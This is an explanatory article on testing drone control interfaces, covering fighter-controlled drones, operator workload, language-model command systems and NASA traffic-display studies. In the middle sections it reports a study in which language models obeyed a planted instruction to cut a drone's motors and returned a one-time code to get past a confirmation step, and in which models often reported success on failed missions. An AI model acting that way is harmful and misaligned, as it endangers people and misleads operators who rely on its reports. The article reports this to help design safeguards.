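The US Air Force is about to have pilots control drones while flying their own aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air.

Several flights have shown that the commands get through. In November 2025, Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that an F-22 pilot had directed a drone from the cockpit, and praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces". In a later trial at Edwards Air Force Base, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone (The Aviationist, 2026, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*). According to the drone's manufacturer, GA-ASI, the pilot could order manoeuvres, change waypoints, and assign patrols and simulated attacks.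 The first flight with one of the new designs took place in early October 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes the pilot as a "quarterback" giving high-level directives.

A manufacturer's announcement is a poor source of information about what confused the pilot. Along with the recordings, an interface team would want the pilots' own accounts of what they thought the drone was doing and what they neglected in their own aircraft while directing it.

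On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, was much less confident than Lockheed Martin. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, quotes him as saying that mental load is already "literally overwhelming" operators' ability to do everything asked of them, and that connecting everything could make it worse. The number of drones per pilot is still unsettled, though ratios from three to eight have come up in the past. Cropsey wants the decisions left to the pilot to be simple and intuitive, like using a phone, which hides its complexity from its owner.

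The comparison holds until a fault occurs. Hunt and colleagues note that summary displays can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to look at individual robots to diagnose faults. A test of a simplified cockpit display should therefore include a drone that reports a healthy status while drifting away from its task.

Cropsey also wants the trial and error to happen in simulation before anyone risks a life. This is the right order, as long as the simulated drones misbehave as real ones do and the pilot has to fly and fight at the same time. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to exchange control of these drones in flight, so the simulator should include handovers between two busy pilots.

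The division of authority is especially important when drones carry weapons. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A, the test version of Anduril's drone, fired a missile at a digital target, and Air Force Materiel Command stressed that people retain oversight of weapon release. Testers could check how well this oversight works by giving a pilot a request to fire on the wrong target during a busy moment and seeing whether the pilot refuses.

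### More autonomy or fewer drones?

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering and operations, argues for more autonomy because one person can't choose routes, prevent collisions, assign objectives and restore radio links for every aircraft in a team before the situation changes. The aircraft should therefore handle the split-second work, while the person sets goals and limits, deals with exceptions and gives authorisation. There is also an economic reason for more autonomy. In The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams says that large-scale drone delivery will need one person to be responsible for very large numbers of drones, but calls the Fort Campbell study a first step and not a final solution.

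Operators can lose track of their drones before their output drops much, as the *FleetScape* pilots did with ten, which is a reason to give each operator fewer. More autonomy doesn't necessarily help, and according to Endsley it can leave the operator less prepared for the cases they still have to handle. Having fewer drones also shortens the queue when all of them need help at once. The drawbacks are higher cost and, if the drones rarely need attention, boredom.

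The fan-out formula separates two kinds of autonomy: flying unattended and waiting safely for help. If better software lets each power-line drone fly unattended for 18 minutes instead of nine, the ordinary estimate rises from seven drones to 13. But if each drone can wait only three minutes in a storm, the operator can still rescue only three. Software that lets a drone land itself somewhere safe and wait half an hour raises the storm limit to 21. So a delivery company has good reason to invest in drones that can wait safely before it adds more drones. A fighter pilot's drones often won't have anywhere safe to wait, which is a reason to start near the low end of the Air Force's range.

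Either way, the team can set the drone limit by testing. It starts with two or three drones, triggers the worst plausible set of simultaneous events after a quiet stretch, and adds drones with fresh crews until one crew misses an important deadline. The limit should be below that point, with a margin for tired crews and bad days.

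## Testing drones that plan for themselves or take spoken orders

The power-line drone always turns for home after thirty seconds without a link, so an operator who is surprised by this once can learn the rule. Operators can't learn a fixed rule this way when software decides what to do anew on each flight. A planner is software that works out a route or a division of work from a goal. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules that somebody wrote. A language model is a learned model trained on text, and it can turn "have another look at the last tower" into commands for the drone.

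Some planners always give the same answer to the same inputs, but the operator still sees variation because the wind, battery level and positions of other drones vary between flights. A language model may behave differently even when the inputs are identical, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) warns. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) measured some of this variation by having 22 language models fly drones, nearly always in simulation. When they repeated 17 trials that had passed, 14 passed again. Another mission called for a take-off, a hold of about ten seconds and a landing. Over 110 trials, the hold lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 holds were within two seconds of ten. The models had no clock and could let time pass only by making another request to the drone's server.

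Developers can set a model's randomness to zero, which makes its responses to identical wording more consistent. But operators rarely phrase an order the same way twice, and the setting doesn't prevent behavior from changing when a supplier replaces the model. Other settings that the operator can't see may matter more. Ramos Silva and Burke gave models text containing a malicious instruction to cut the drone's motors. One model cut them in all ten trials with its reasoning turned off (the drone was on the ground and disarmed), but refused every time with reasoning turned on.

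A state table like the Orca's can't list everything such a drone might do. Testers can still ask operators what the drone will do next, but the right answer is now the plan for that flight, which the operator has to get from the interface. It also makes sense to limit how much of the job varies. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests on one autopilot, a fixed script passed all eight routine and safety missions it flew, faster than the language models and with exact timing. So a designer could keep "hold" and "land" as ordinary buttons and use the language model only for requests that can't be scripted.

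### Showing the plan before the drone flies it

A plan preview shows the route and the order of tasks while the operator can still reject them. It is most useful when the operator hasn't chosen the details. Ramos Silva and Burke tested models on a mission to use a map service to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return. The models passed 37 of 51 trials. An operator who says "fly to the nearest hospital" can't agree to a particular hospital until the map shows which one.

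The operator also has to be able to check the preview. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026), the system turns an order into lines of code and waits for the user to confirm them. A surveyor who doesn't program can confirm the code without being able to tell whether it is right.

*PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a test that would suit drones. Participants watched either a video of the mapped scene or a simulation of the robot carrying out its plan, then predicted whether the plan would succeed. Some plans were impossible, such as having a one-armed robot pick up a mug before opening the fridge. Others ran but left things in the wrong place. A drone test needs both kinds, but especially plans that run and do the wrong thing, because software can often detect an impossible plan, while only the operator knows what the order meant. Testers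 could show the operator ten power-line routes, three with faults, and count how many of the faulty ones the operator launches.

Previews get harder to use as the fleet grows. The pilots in *FleetScape* wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the site with the drones' routes drawn on it. They could leave a drone on automatic inspection, place waypoints for it or fly it by hand. Pilots said the routes helped them see where drones were heading, but their score for predicting how many drones would stop within the next minute fell from 0.83 with five drones to 0.61 with fifteen. Every version showed the routes, so the study couldn't measure how much they helped.

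One pilot said that keeping a large fleet safe took priority and left little capacity for improving the plan. That is a bad sign for any design that relies on the operator to check plans. *FleetScape* also estimates a fan-out of 10.6 drones, but treats it as an upper bound because real radio delays and position errors would lengthen each intervention.

Details of the display also caused problems. In an early prototype, the view jumped to whichever drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots lost track of the wider mission, so the designers made the movement gentler. Another pilot confused scanned points with planned waypoints and became unsure what the drones were doing. Testing a preview on its own screen would miss both problems.

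### Reading the order back

A drone interface should respond to a spoken order by stating what the drone is about to do, so that the operator can catch a mistake. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions for the same reason, but repeating the operator's words isn't enough for a drone interface. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues found in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) that their system confused "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. If an operator says "stop what you are doing", even a perfect transcript doesn't show which command the system chose, but "Drone two will end its survey and land" shows that it chose "abort".

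One system for spoken orders had to pick one of 13 actions and one of nine drones or groups. Researchers tested it on computer-generated orders in 14 voices, with and without background noise. With a step that corrected likely transcription errors, it got both the action and the drone right 70% of the time in clean audio and 63% in noise. Without that step, the figures were 51% and 42%. Drones were harder to identify than actions because the system transcribed "two" as "too" and "red" as "read".

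These error rates don't represent real operations, because the researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of some orders and corrupted others, and some of the artificial speech was hard even for people to understand. Accuracy also varied between voices. Before correction, it was 70.7% for an Indian woman's voice and 60.5% for an Indian man's. One voice of each is too few to compare women and men in general, but the difference shows that a system with good average accuracy can still often get a particular operator's orders wrong.

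In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for spoken interfaces that let people easily detect when the system has misunderstood them. It also wants the system to treat repeated requests and quick corrections as signs of a misunderstanding. Testers can look for the same signs in their recordings, such as when the operator on the power-line flight dragged a waypoint twice.

Orders are also becoming less predictable. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) describes a move from fixed lists of commands to spontaneous speech, so that beginners don't have to memorise a list. Testers could work through every command on a fixed list, but now they have to collect realistic wording. They can do this by describing a situation and letting the operator decide what to say. Giving operators sentences to read aloud would hide how much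 their wording varies.

Even when the read-back is correct, the flight can be wrong, as when a ten-second hold lasts one second. Of the 124 failed trials in Ramos Silva and Burke's study, 62 ended with a message from the model reporting success. In 23 of those 62, the drone's server had sent an accurate message that could be mistaken for confirmation that the task was complete, most often the word "success" when it had only accepted a movement command. The screen should therefore use the drone's position and flight records, not the model's message, to show that a task is done. A useful test is to have the drone accept an order but not carry it out, while the chat window reports that the mission is complete.

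### When reasons help and when they add work

Explaining the automation's advice seems to help people judge it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants working with uncrewed vehicles used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload when the interface showed more of the basis for it. Telling them how confident the automation was did not make them more accurate. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with a high level of explanation and 18 seconds with a medium one. Workload ratings were also slightly lower with the high level, at 53.0 against 57.6.

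More explanation raised trust in the first experiment but made no difference in the second, where people trusted reliable automation more than unreliable automation regardless of how much the automation explained. A *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers remotely supervised ships, concludes that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust.

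Giving operators more information doesn't always reduce their workload. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants followed drones that explained their own actions. The median workload rating was 66 in the lightest scenario and about 85 in the two where several events happened at once. Scenarios with more events also had more explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the higher ratings. But an operator dealing with several events has less time to read than one choosing between two options, who can usually finish reading before deciding.

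In several experiments, people only choose between options. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for example, 73 students each chose the better of two vehicles for 150 missions in a row. In about a third of the experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, people responded to the automation's proposals, sometimes by picking the best one. In another experiment, they looked for broken constraints in a drone's mission plan, which is much closer to an operator's job.

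A drone team can test for misplaced trust directly. For example, the planner might skip tower 14 and list low battery as the reason when the battery display reads 70%. Half the operators see the faulty plan with the reason and half see it without. If fewer operators catch the fault when they see the reason, the explanation is making the interface more dangerous.

### Who answers "are you sure?"

An interface can also prompt the operator to confirm an order it may have misread. Ameri and colleagues set two confidence thresholds. The drone acts if confidence is above the higher threshold. The system prompts the operator to confirm the order if confidence is between the two, and to repeat it if confidence is below the lower one. Critical commands such as "abort" need confirmation at any level of confidence. This exception is sensible because the model that may have misread the order also produces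 the confidence score, which can be high even when the interpretation is wrong.

If the system asks operators to confirm every order but misreads only one in 50, the correct answer to 49 of every 50 prompts is "yes", and operators will probably learn to give it without reading. Ameri and colleagues also warn that constant prompts make a system unusable. Their study had no human participants, so they couldn't find out how many prompts people tolerate or how many errors people catch. Testers could compare a version that always asks with one that asks when uncertain and one that asks only before irreversible actions.

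The confirmation prompt must also reach a person. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, a dangerous command triggered an "are you sure?" message with a one-time code, but the message went back to the language model. Models that were following a malicious instruction returned the code and cut the motors. The virtual fence, which the models couldn't alter, blocked the command in all 62 trials where a model tried to send the drone outside it. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but have not built one.

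### Watching clips and giving orders

In *Chat with UAV*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots to judge a language-model system. Twenty compared it with a conventional ground station, and 40 compared it with two other language-model systems. Each person watched recorded clips of five tasks and picked a favourite system for each task. The new system received 55 of the 100 choices in the ground station comparison, too close to an even split to mean much. It did better against the other two language-model systems, receiving 95 of 200 choices while they received 65 and 40.

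None of these 40 viewers gave an order, so they had no intention of their own to compare with the drone's behaviour. They had no deadline and nothing to stop, and the clips showed completed tasks. Someone can prefer the smoother flight without being able to tell that the drone is flying to the wrong building. The viewers also voted on which system was easier to use without having used any of them. Their preferences are some evidence of how the flights looked, but not of whether an operator would notice a misread order.

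In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), eighteen volunteers, three of them experts, gave live orders to simulated robots during emergencies at a chemical plant. They worked with and without a system that drafted plans for them to confirm or revise. The system cut the non-experts' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds and improved the quality of plans. Its effect on strain is less clear, because the abstract reports a 49% fall in physiological stress, while the results section gives 49% for workload ratings and about 11% for stress.

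Chen and colleagues count it as a success that people intervened less, 0.79 times on average instead of 3.49. They may be right, but people who miss errors also intervene less. With the system, experts intervened 1.1 times on average and non-experts 0.3, and the experts ended up with better plans (9.8 against 9.0). Perhaps the non-experts accepted plans they should have changed, though three experts are too few to be sure. In a separate test, human verification was well worth the extra time. Removing it cut planning time from 15.2 seconds to 2.5, but lowered plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9 and completed tasks from about 98 to 57.

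*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) reports that when people working with a robot noticed that a spoken or typed request had produced an incoherent plan, they went back to the previous plan and tried again. This "undo" is worth copying where a drone can safely hover in the meantime. But a study that records only the errors people noticed can't measure the share they missed. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), whose simulated drones found the incident in 95.7% of 255 missions, leaves error detection to a future user study.

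### Planting misreadings

Waiting for errors to occur naturally takes too long. If a system misreads 2% of orders, a session of 25 orders has only a 40% chance of including a misreading, according to the discovery formula (1 − 0.98^25). Twelve operators completing one session each would encounter about six misreadings in total, some of them harmless, and collecting 30 would take around 60 sessions.

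It is better to measure two rates separately. The misreading rate needs no test sessions, because a computer can run thousands of recorded orders through the system, as long as the recordings come from real operators in realistic noise. For the catch rate, testers plant misreadings and count how many the operator stops before the drone acts. The share of orders on which the drone acts wrongly is then:

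misreading rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 2% of orders are misread and operators catch 75% of those errors, one order in 200 will be misread without being caught. At 25 orders a session, that would happen about once every eight sessions.

The planted errors should resemble ones the system really makes. Here are some for a team inspecting power lines with several drones.

| Spoken order | Planted interpretation | What could reveal it | Deadline for catching it |
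|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspend the survey" | Abort and land | The read-back mentions landing | Before the drone descends |
| "Drone two, inspect the next tower" | Drone three inspects it | The map highlights the wrong drone | Before drone three leaves its own task |
| "Climb to fifty metres" | Go to fifteen metres | The height in the read-back | Before the drone descends towards the wires |
| "Return to base", with no drone named | All drones return | Several routes turn towards home | Before the other drones abandon their work |

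The testers' software should swap the command before the interface produces its read-back, so that the read-back, the preview and the drone's behaviour all match the wrong interpretation. If only the behaviour changes, the operator can't catch the error before the drone acts. Testers should note whether each operator caught the error from the read-back, from the preview, from the drone's movement or not at all, to learn which remedy worked. They should also count the correct orders that each operator rejected, because an operator who challenges every read-back will catch every error but get very little done.

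Planting errors also biases the test. Two planted errors in 25 orders is already four times the natural rate in this example, and operators become more watchful after the first. The first error should therefore come late, after a long run of correct orders, and the team should report it separately. If nine of twelve operators catch it, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%. Adding the later errors would narrow the interval but probably make the interface look better than it is.

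### After a model update

An update can change the drone's behaviour without changing the layout of its controls. Chen and colleagues tested different language models in the same planning system, with five trials for each. Average plan quality ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 and planning time from 1.7 to 18.6 seconds. A new speech recogniser, or a change to the model's standing instructions, could have similar effects.

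The team can start by running its recorded orders through the new version, many times each. A single pass is weak evidence, since three of 17 successful trials failed when repeated. To be 95% confident that the system misreads a dangerous order less than 1% of the time, the team needs about 300 runs without a misreading, which is practical only if the runs are automated. It should compare the kinds of error as well as the number, since a version that makes fewer mistakes overall may have started confusing "suspend" with "abort". The automated runs should also cover the virtual fence and other limits outside the model.

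Operators need to come back for more testing if the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, asks for confirmation more or less often, words its read-backs differently or produces plans that look different. Some of them should know the old version well, because they may expect the new one to behave the same way. The pilot at Nogales was similarly used to how his levers had worked.

The team should repeat the planted-misreading test after every update, even one that only reduces errors. Endsley argues that people check automation less when it is reliable, so operators may catch a smaller share of misreadings when the system misreads 0.2% of orders than they did when it misread 2%. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, customers may end up flying with one that nobody tested, so the team should fix the version in the contract and record it for every session.

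## Fixing what was found and testing again

A round of testing usually reveals more faults than a team has time to fix. The team has to decide which faults matter most, choose a fix for each, and then check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else.

### Which faults to fix first

Suppose twelve operators survey the power line in six pairs, and each pair hands control of the drone from station A to station B partway along. Ten of the twelve hesitate over the icon for "hold". Eleven miss the "RTL" label when the link comes back after a long outage.

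The testers also find a fault in the handover. Each station stores its own height for the lost-link route. The operator at station A has raised it to 120 metres because a ridge lies between the line and the launch point. When station B accepts control, it sends the drone its own default of 60 metres. The change appears only on a settings page, which three of the six receiving operators never look at.

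If the team ranks faults by how many people stumbled, the handover comes last. But a count of stumbles leaves out what happens next.

| Fault | Who got it wrong | How often the situation arises | Chance of recovery | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear "hold" icon | 10 of 12 operators | Every flight | Almost certain, within seconds | A short delay |
| Missed "RTL" label | 11 of 12 operators | One flight in 50 | Good, within a minute or two | Wasted battery and a drone out of place |
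| Lost-link height changed at handover | 3 of 6 receivers | One handover in 1,000 precedes a lost link behind the ridge | None, because no command gets through | The drone hits the ridge |

The chance of harm is the chance that the situation arises, times the chance that the operator gets it wrong, times the chance that nobody recovers. For the handover, that is 0.001 × 0.5 × 1, or one crash in 2,000 handovers. A company that makes 20 handovers a day could expect a crash about every 100 days.

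Three of the six operators missed the change, but with only six tested, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Even at 12%, the company would lose a drone roughly every 14 months, so fixing the handover still comes first.

It is safer to sort the faults by their worst likely result, and use the chance of harm to order those with similar results. Multiplying the chance of harm by a consequence score from 1 to 5 can rank a very common annoyance above a rare crash. The chance of recovery is the easiest of these figures to overestimate, because operators in a simulator often have little else to do. Testers should count only recoveries that operators made without help.

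A serious finding can easily get lost in a list of comments. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, lists comments from people who tried a research control station at NASA's Langley Research Center. One entry concerns an operator who did not notice until after the flight that the link had been lost. Seven other entries are about traffic information, such as making the icons match the type of aircraft. A team that started with the largest group of comments would work on traffic information before the more serious problem of the unnoticed lost link.

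### Stronger and weaker fixes

A strong fix works even when the operator is tired, busy or new to the job. Here are six kinds of fix, strongest first, applied to the handover fault.

| Fix | At the handover | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mode or function | Store the height only on the drone, so the stations have no copy to send | Somebody sets the wrong height to begin with |
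| Block the dangerous action | Refuse the transfer while the heights differ | The crew can't move control away from a failing station |
| Make the state visible | Draw the route home in profile on both screens, with the ridge | The receiver doesn't look |
| Add an alert | Show "Lost-link height changed from 120 m to 60 m" | The receiver dismisses it |
| Change the procedure | Have the receiver read the height aloud | A busy crew skips the step |
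| Train | Teach operators that accepting control resets the height | They forget, or a new colleague hasn't taken the course |

This order comes from general safety practice, not from experiments on drone interfaces, so a team can depart from it for a good reason, such as when a lock would prevent the transfer of control from a failing station. Storing the height only on the drone seems best here, since nobody needs three copies of it. That means changing the software on the drone and in both stations, which may take months. The team could use the read-aloud procedure in the meantime, as long as it sets a date for replacing that procedure.

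In that procedure, the receiver has to read the height after station B has taken over. If the crew checks the height before the transfer, both operators will agree on 120 metres, and accepting control will then change it to 60.

Alerts are popular because they are easy to add. But operators in the MPATH tests reported several nuisance error alerts in a typical flight, and one who did notice a lost link was told that this was normal. Politowicz and colleagues warn that people who keep dismissing alerts may stop reading them. They also warn that dragging MPATH's slider to confirm an action can become a reflex. If the handover alert appears whenever two heights differ by a metre, operators will soon dismiss it too. They are more likely to read an alert that appears only when the new height is too low for the terrain.

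### Retesting the fix and everything around it

The team needs fresh operators to retest the handover, because the first twelve now know about the 60-metre default.

Suppose six new crews all pass. If half of all receivers would still miss the change, the chance of six passes in a row is only 1.6%, so the fix has almost certainly helped. But six passes are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39%, so they can't show that the fault is gone.

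A team can also test the stronger fixes without using up operators. If the height is stored only on the drone, an engineer can run ten thousand simulated handovers overnight and check that it never changes. A team can test training only by watching people, then watching them again some months later to see what they remember.

A fix can also create new faults. With the height stored only on the drone, neither station can read it while the link is down, which is when an operator might want to know how high the drone is flying. The screens would have to show the last known height and its age. The team would discover this fault only by repeating its lost-link scenarios, even though the fix was not meant to affect lost links.

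Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing that worked has broken. The Orca's new software needed such a test before it flew. A computer can repeat every scenario that doesn't depend on human judgment, but people need to repeat the scenarios in which the change affects what they see, do or expect.

The team should also write down in advance when it will stop, because people who are behind schedule are good at finding reasons why the last failure was a fluke. For this drone, the rule might be to stop when:

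- no known fault could plausibly injure somebody or destroy the drone
- eight new crews in a row have passed the handover scenario
- every earlier scenario has passed on the final version of the software

Running out of money ends the testing, but it doesn't mean the interface has passed. The rule should also cover fixes that don't work. After two failed attempts to reword an alert, the team should try a stronger kind of fix instead of a third wording.

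### Changing the design after one participant

Rapid iterative testing and evaluation (RITE) speeds up this cycle. The sessions look like ordinary usability tests, but the team changes the interface as soon as it has identified a problem and a clear solution, sometimes after watching a single participant. The next participants try the new version.

An early case of this method was the tutorial for the computer game *Age of Empires II*. The computing magazine cs4fn points out that a team using the method has its most usable version so far whenever time runs out, besides getting the usual benefits of several small rounds. The developers ended up with an engaging tutorial for beginners, but they had no tutorial built with ordinary testing to compare it with, and cs4fn concedes that one case study doesn't prove much.

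GitLab's *Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation (RITE)* describes how the software company uses the method. Testers start with three participants and add two more. If they find a problem, they fix it and start again with three new people. If all five participants finish without a problem, the study ends. GitLab makes quick fixes, such as relabelling a button, only when the problem's cause and solution are obvious.

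The team risks changing the interface in response to chance results. Suppose a label confuses only five operators in 100, and the first participant is one of them. The team rewords it, and the new wording confuses 15 in 100. The next five participants still have a 44% chance of all understanding it, and if they do, the team will wrongly conclude that the new wording is an improvement.

Restarting the test after every failure adds to the problem, because even a useless fix will pass eventually. Suppose a fault affects 31% of operators, and the team makes four fixes that do nothing, testing each until somebody fails or five people pass. By the discovery formula, the chance that at least one of the fixes passes is about 49%. The team should therefore report how many attempts it made and require more consecutive passes after each failure.

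Seeing a problem with one participant is sometimes enough to justify a fix. This is true of the handover fault, because the log shows station B sending the wrong height, which it would do with any operator. If a participant hesitates over an icon, the cause might be the icon or the participant's tiredness, so it makes sense to wait until a second person hesitates too. RITE is well suited to labels and layouts in an early mock-up, but poorly suited to flight software, where each change should trigger another round of regression tests.

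### How much a round of testing improves a design

The best-known figures come from a 1993 article by Nielsen. Across four case studies, the median improvement in overall usability was 165% from the first version to the last and 38% per round. These figures are consistent, since three successive improvements of 38% compound to about 163%.

Four projects is a very small sample, and the figures compare each project's last version with its first. A poor first version leaves more room for improvement, so a team that starts with a careful design shouldn't expect a 38% improvement each round.

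A more controlled experiment found smaller gains. *The Value of Iterative Design* (Bailey, 2005) describes a study Skip Bailey published in 1993, in which programmers each built a system and improved it over three or four rounds. According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, the programmers made their changes after watching videotapes of three people trying to use the system. By the end, users completed 16% more tasks successfully and their performance times improved by 26%. Human Factors International interprets the wider research as showing that each round helps, but usually only modestly.

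There is less published evidence for iterative testing than its popularity suggests. The typical study, like *Age of Empires II*, covers a single case. *Conducting Iterative Usability Testing on a Web Site* notes that few peer-reviewed studies had demonstrated the value of iterative testing, and adds a case study of a US Census Bureau website. Teams whose redesigns made things worse probably have less reason to publish, which would make the average gain look larger than it is.

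Cost may be one reason for the shortage. In *Guerrilla HCI*, Nielsen puts the cost of one research project on iterative design, with 99 test subjects, at $62,786, and worries that such figures make ordinary testing look too expensive to try. A project of that size is certainly out of reach for a drone maker with a dozen trained operators.

### NASA's traffic displays

NASA's work on traffic displays is a better test of iteration for drones, because the researchers measured what pilots did in every round. Pilots on board an aircraft look out for other traffic and stay "well clear" of it. A drone pilot relies instead on a detect-and-avoid system, made up of sensors, software that predicts conflicts, and a traffic display. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, was preparing minimum requirements for these systems, and NASA wanted to find out how little a display could show while still letting pilots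 keep their drones a safe distance from other aircraft.

In a cockpit, "well clear" is a matter of judgment, but an experiment needs a definition. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, set out the one that the standards committee accepted. Roughly, a drone loses well clear if it would pass within 4,000 feet of the other aircraft horizontally, the height difference is under 450 feet, and a quantity called modified tau is under 35 seconds. Modified tau approximates the time left until the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart:

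modified tau = (r² − 4,000²) ÷ (r × closing speed)

Here r is the distance in feet between the drone and the other aircraft, and the closing speed is in feet per second. If an aircraft three nautical miles away is at the same height and heading straight for the drone, with a closing speed of 300 knots, modified tau is about 34 seconds and the drone has already lost well clear.

The researchers compared three kinds of display. An informative display shows the traffic and gives alerts, but leaves the pilot to work out what to do. A suggestive display also shows which manoeuvres would be safe and which wouldn't. A directive display recommends one manoeuvre. *Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations in Support of SC-228* (Fern, 2017) brings together the results of four simulations.

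| Round | Displays compared | Average time to respond to an alert | Predicted losses of well clear that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic and advanced, each on its own screen or on the main map | 38 seconds | 44% |
| 2 | Information only, or with a planning tool, recommended manoeuvres or both | 15 seconds | 13% |
| 3 | Information only, a planning tool, and two kinds of coloured bands | 24 seconds with time to consult a controller, 14 seconds without | 4% |
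| 4 | Coloured bands, on their own screen or on the main map | 18 to 19 seconds with time to consult a controller, 8 to 12 seconds without | 3% |

(The times for round four are medians, and they run to the pilot's first command instead of the last one.)

*An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, describes the first round in more detail. Twelve military drone pilots each flew four 37-minute missions. On average, they took 41.8 seconds to respond with the basic displays and 34.0 seconds with the advanced ones. (The paper puts the difference at 13.79 seconds, but its averages are 7.79 seconds apart.) The researchers also timed each stage of the response. With the advanced displays, pilots started entering a manoeuvre no sooner, but then took 13 seconds to finish it instead of 22. The extra tools seem to have helped them decide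 what to do rather than notice the problem.

The advanced displays had several new features at once, so the second round tested the features separately. Pilots lost well clear in 23% of encounters with information only, 16% with the planning tool, 8% with recommended manoeuvres and 5% with both. None of these differences was statistically significant. Fern points out that the manoeuvre recommendation tool was built into the navigation controls, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

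*The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* reports on a comparison of four levels of guidance. Pilots spent the least time on a manoeuvre when the display recommended one, but they preferred a tool that let them try out their own ideas and see how safe each would be.

The committee then ruled out directive guidance as a minimum requirement, although it had produced the best results so far. Rorie, Fern and colleagues explain in *Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System* (2017) that directive guidance would have been too difficult to certify. The later rounds therefore looked only for the best suggestive display.

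In the third round, 16 military pilots each used four displays. With the planning tool, pilots turned an arrow on the map, and the arrow's colour showed how dangerous that heading would be. The "Omni Bands" display used the same software but always showed the danger levels as coloured arcs around the drone. Pilots lost well clear in 9% of encounters with information only, 4% with the planning tool, 3% with a simpler set of bands and none with Omni Bands.

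Mueller and colleagues analysed the same round and got higher figures, ranging from 4% with Omni Bands to just under 20% with information only. They counted some losses for which the pilot got no alert because the aircraft were already moving apart, a choice they call debatable. By either count, Omni Bands did significantly better than information only.

Their analysis also sorted the losses by cause, which is more useful to a designer than the total. Some pilots chose a manoeuvre that was too small, some responded too slowly, and some turned back to their route while the other aircraft was still in the way. With Omni Bands, nobody lost well clear in any of these ways. More warning time alone was not enough, as pilots using the information-only display still lost well clear in nine of the 36 encounters where they had 70 to 80 seconds' notice, compared with eight of 96 on the other displays.

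Once a loss of well clear was unavoidable, the bands no longer showed the pilot any safe direction. NASA ran a smaller simulation with ten pilots to compare two methods of showing the quickest way out. The simulation found no substantive difference, so Shively and Fern (2016), in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, concluded that manufacturers could use either one.

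The fourth round tested the draft requirements as a whole. The researchers removed information that the draft did not require, such as other aircraft's call signs and ground speeds, and had 16 military pilots use the resulting display. The pilots lost well clear in 16 of 466 encounters, about the same rate as before, so the missing information had apparently not been essential. This round was in effect a regression test, and it revealed another problem. Two pilots had sent the drone to a new height without noticing that the bands no longer showed that height as safe. The height bands were at the far left of the screen, where pilots often ignored them. Rorie and colleagues report that the committee added a requirement to its draft to put the bands nearer the centre of the pilot's view. This was the last experiment in the series, so the new position was not tested in a further round.

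### What the NASA figures can support

Losses of well clear fell from 44% to 3% over the four rounds, but better displays account for only part of the drop. Shively and Fern say NASA also improved the simulation and the test procedure between rounds. They list training on the displays and on "well clear" among the problems in round one. The definition of "well clear" also changed after the first round, which used a threshold of 40 seconds to the closest approach.

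Results from the information-only displays, which gave pilots no guidance in either round, show roughly how much these other changes mattered. Pilots using these displays lost well clear in 23% of encounters in round two and 9% in round three. The two displays were not identical, but most of that improvement probably came from something other than the design.

Comparisons within a round are much more trustworthy than comparisons between rounds, because the same pilots flew every display under the same conditions. For this reason, NASA carried some displays over from one round to the next as "anchors". Any drone team could do the same when it retests the handover, by having a few of the new crews use the old version to check that the scenario is still as hard as it was.

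According to Fern, the results informed the draft standard's requirement for bands, its alert levels and when those alerts appear. They also helped to set the radar's range. Pilots needed about 15 seconds to respond and another 10 to consult a controller. Adding about 30 seconds for the drone to manoeuvre and the 35-second threshold gives 90 seconds, which corresponds to a detection range of roughly eight nautical miles. RTCA published the standard, DO-365, in May 2017.

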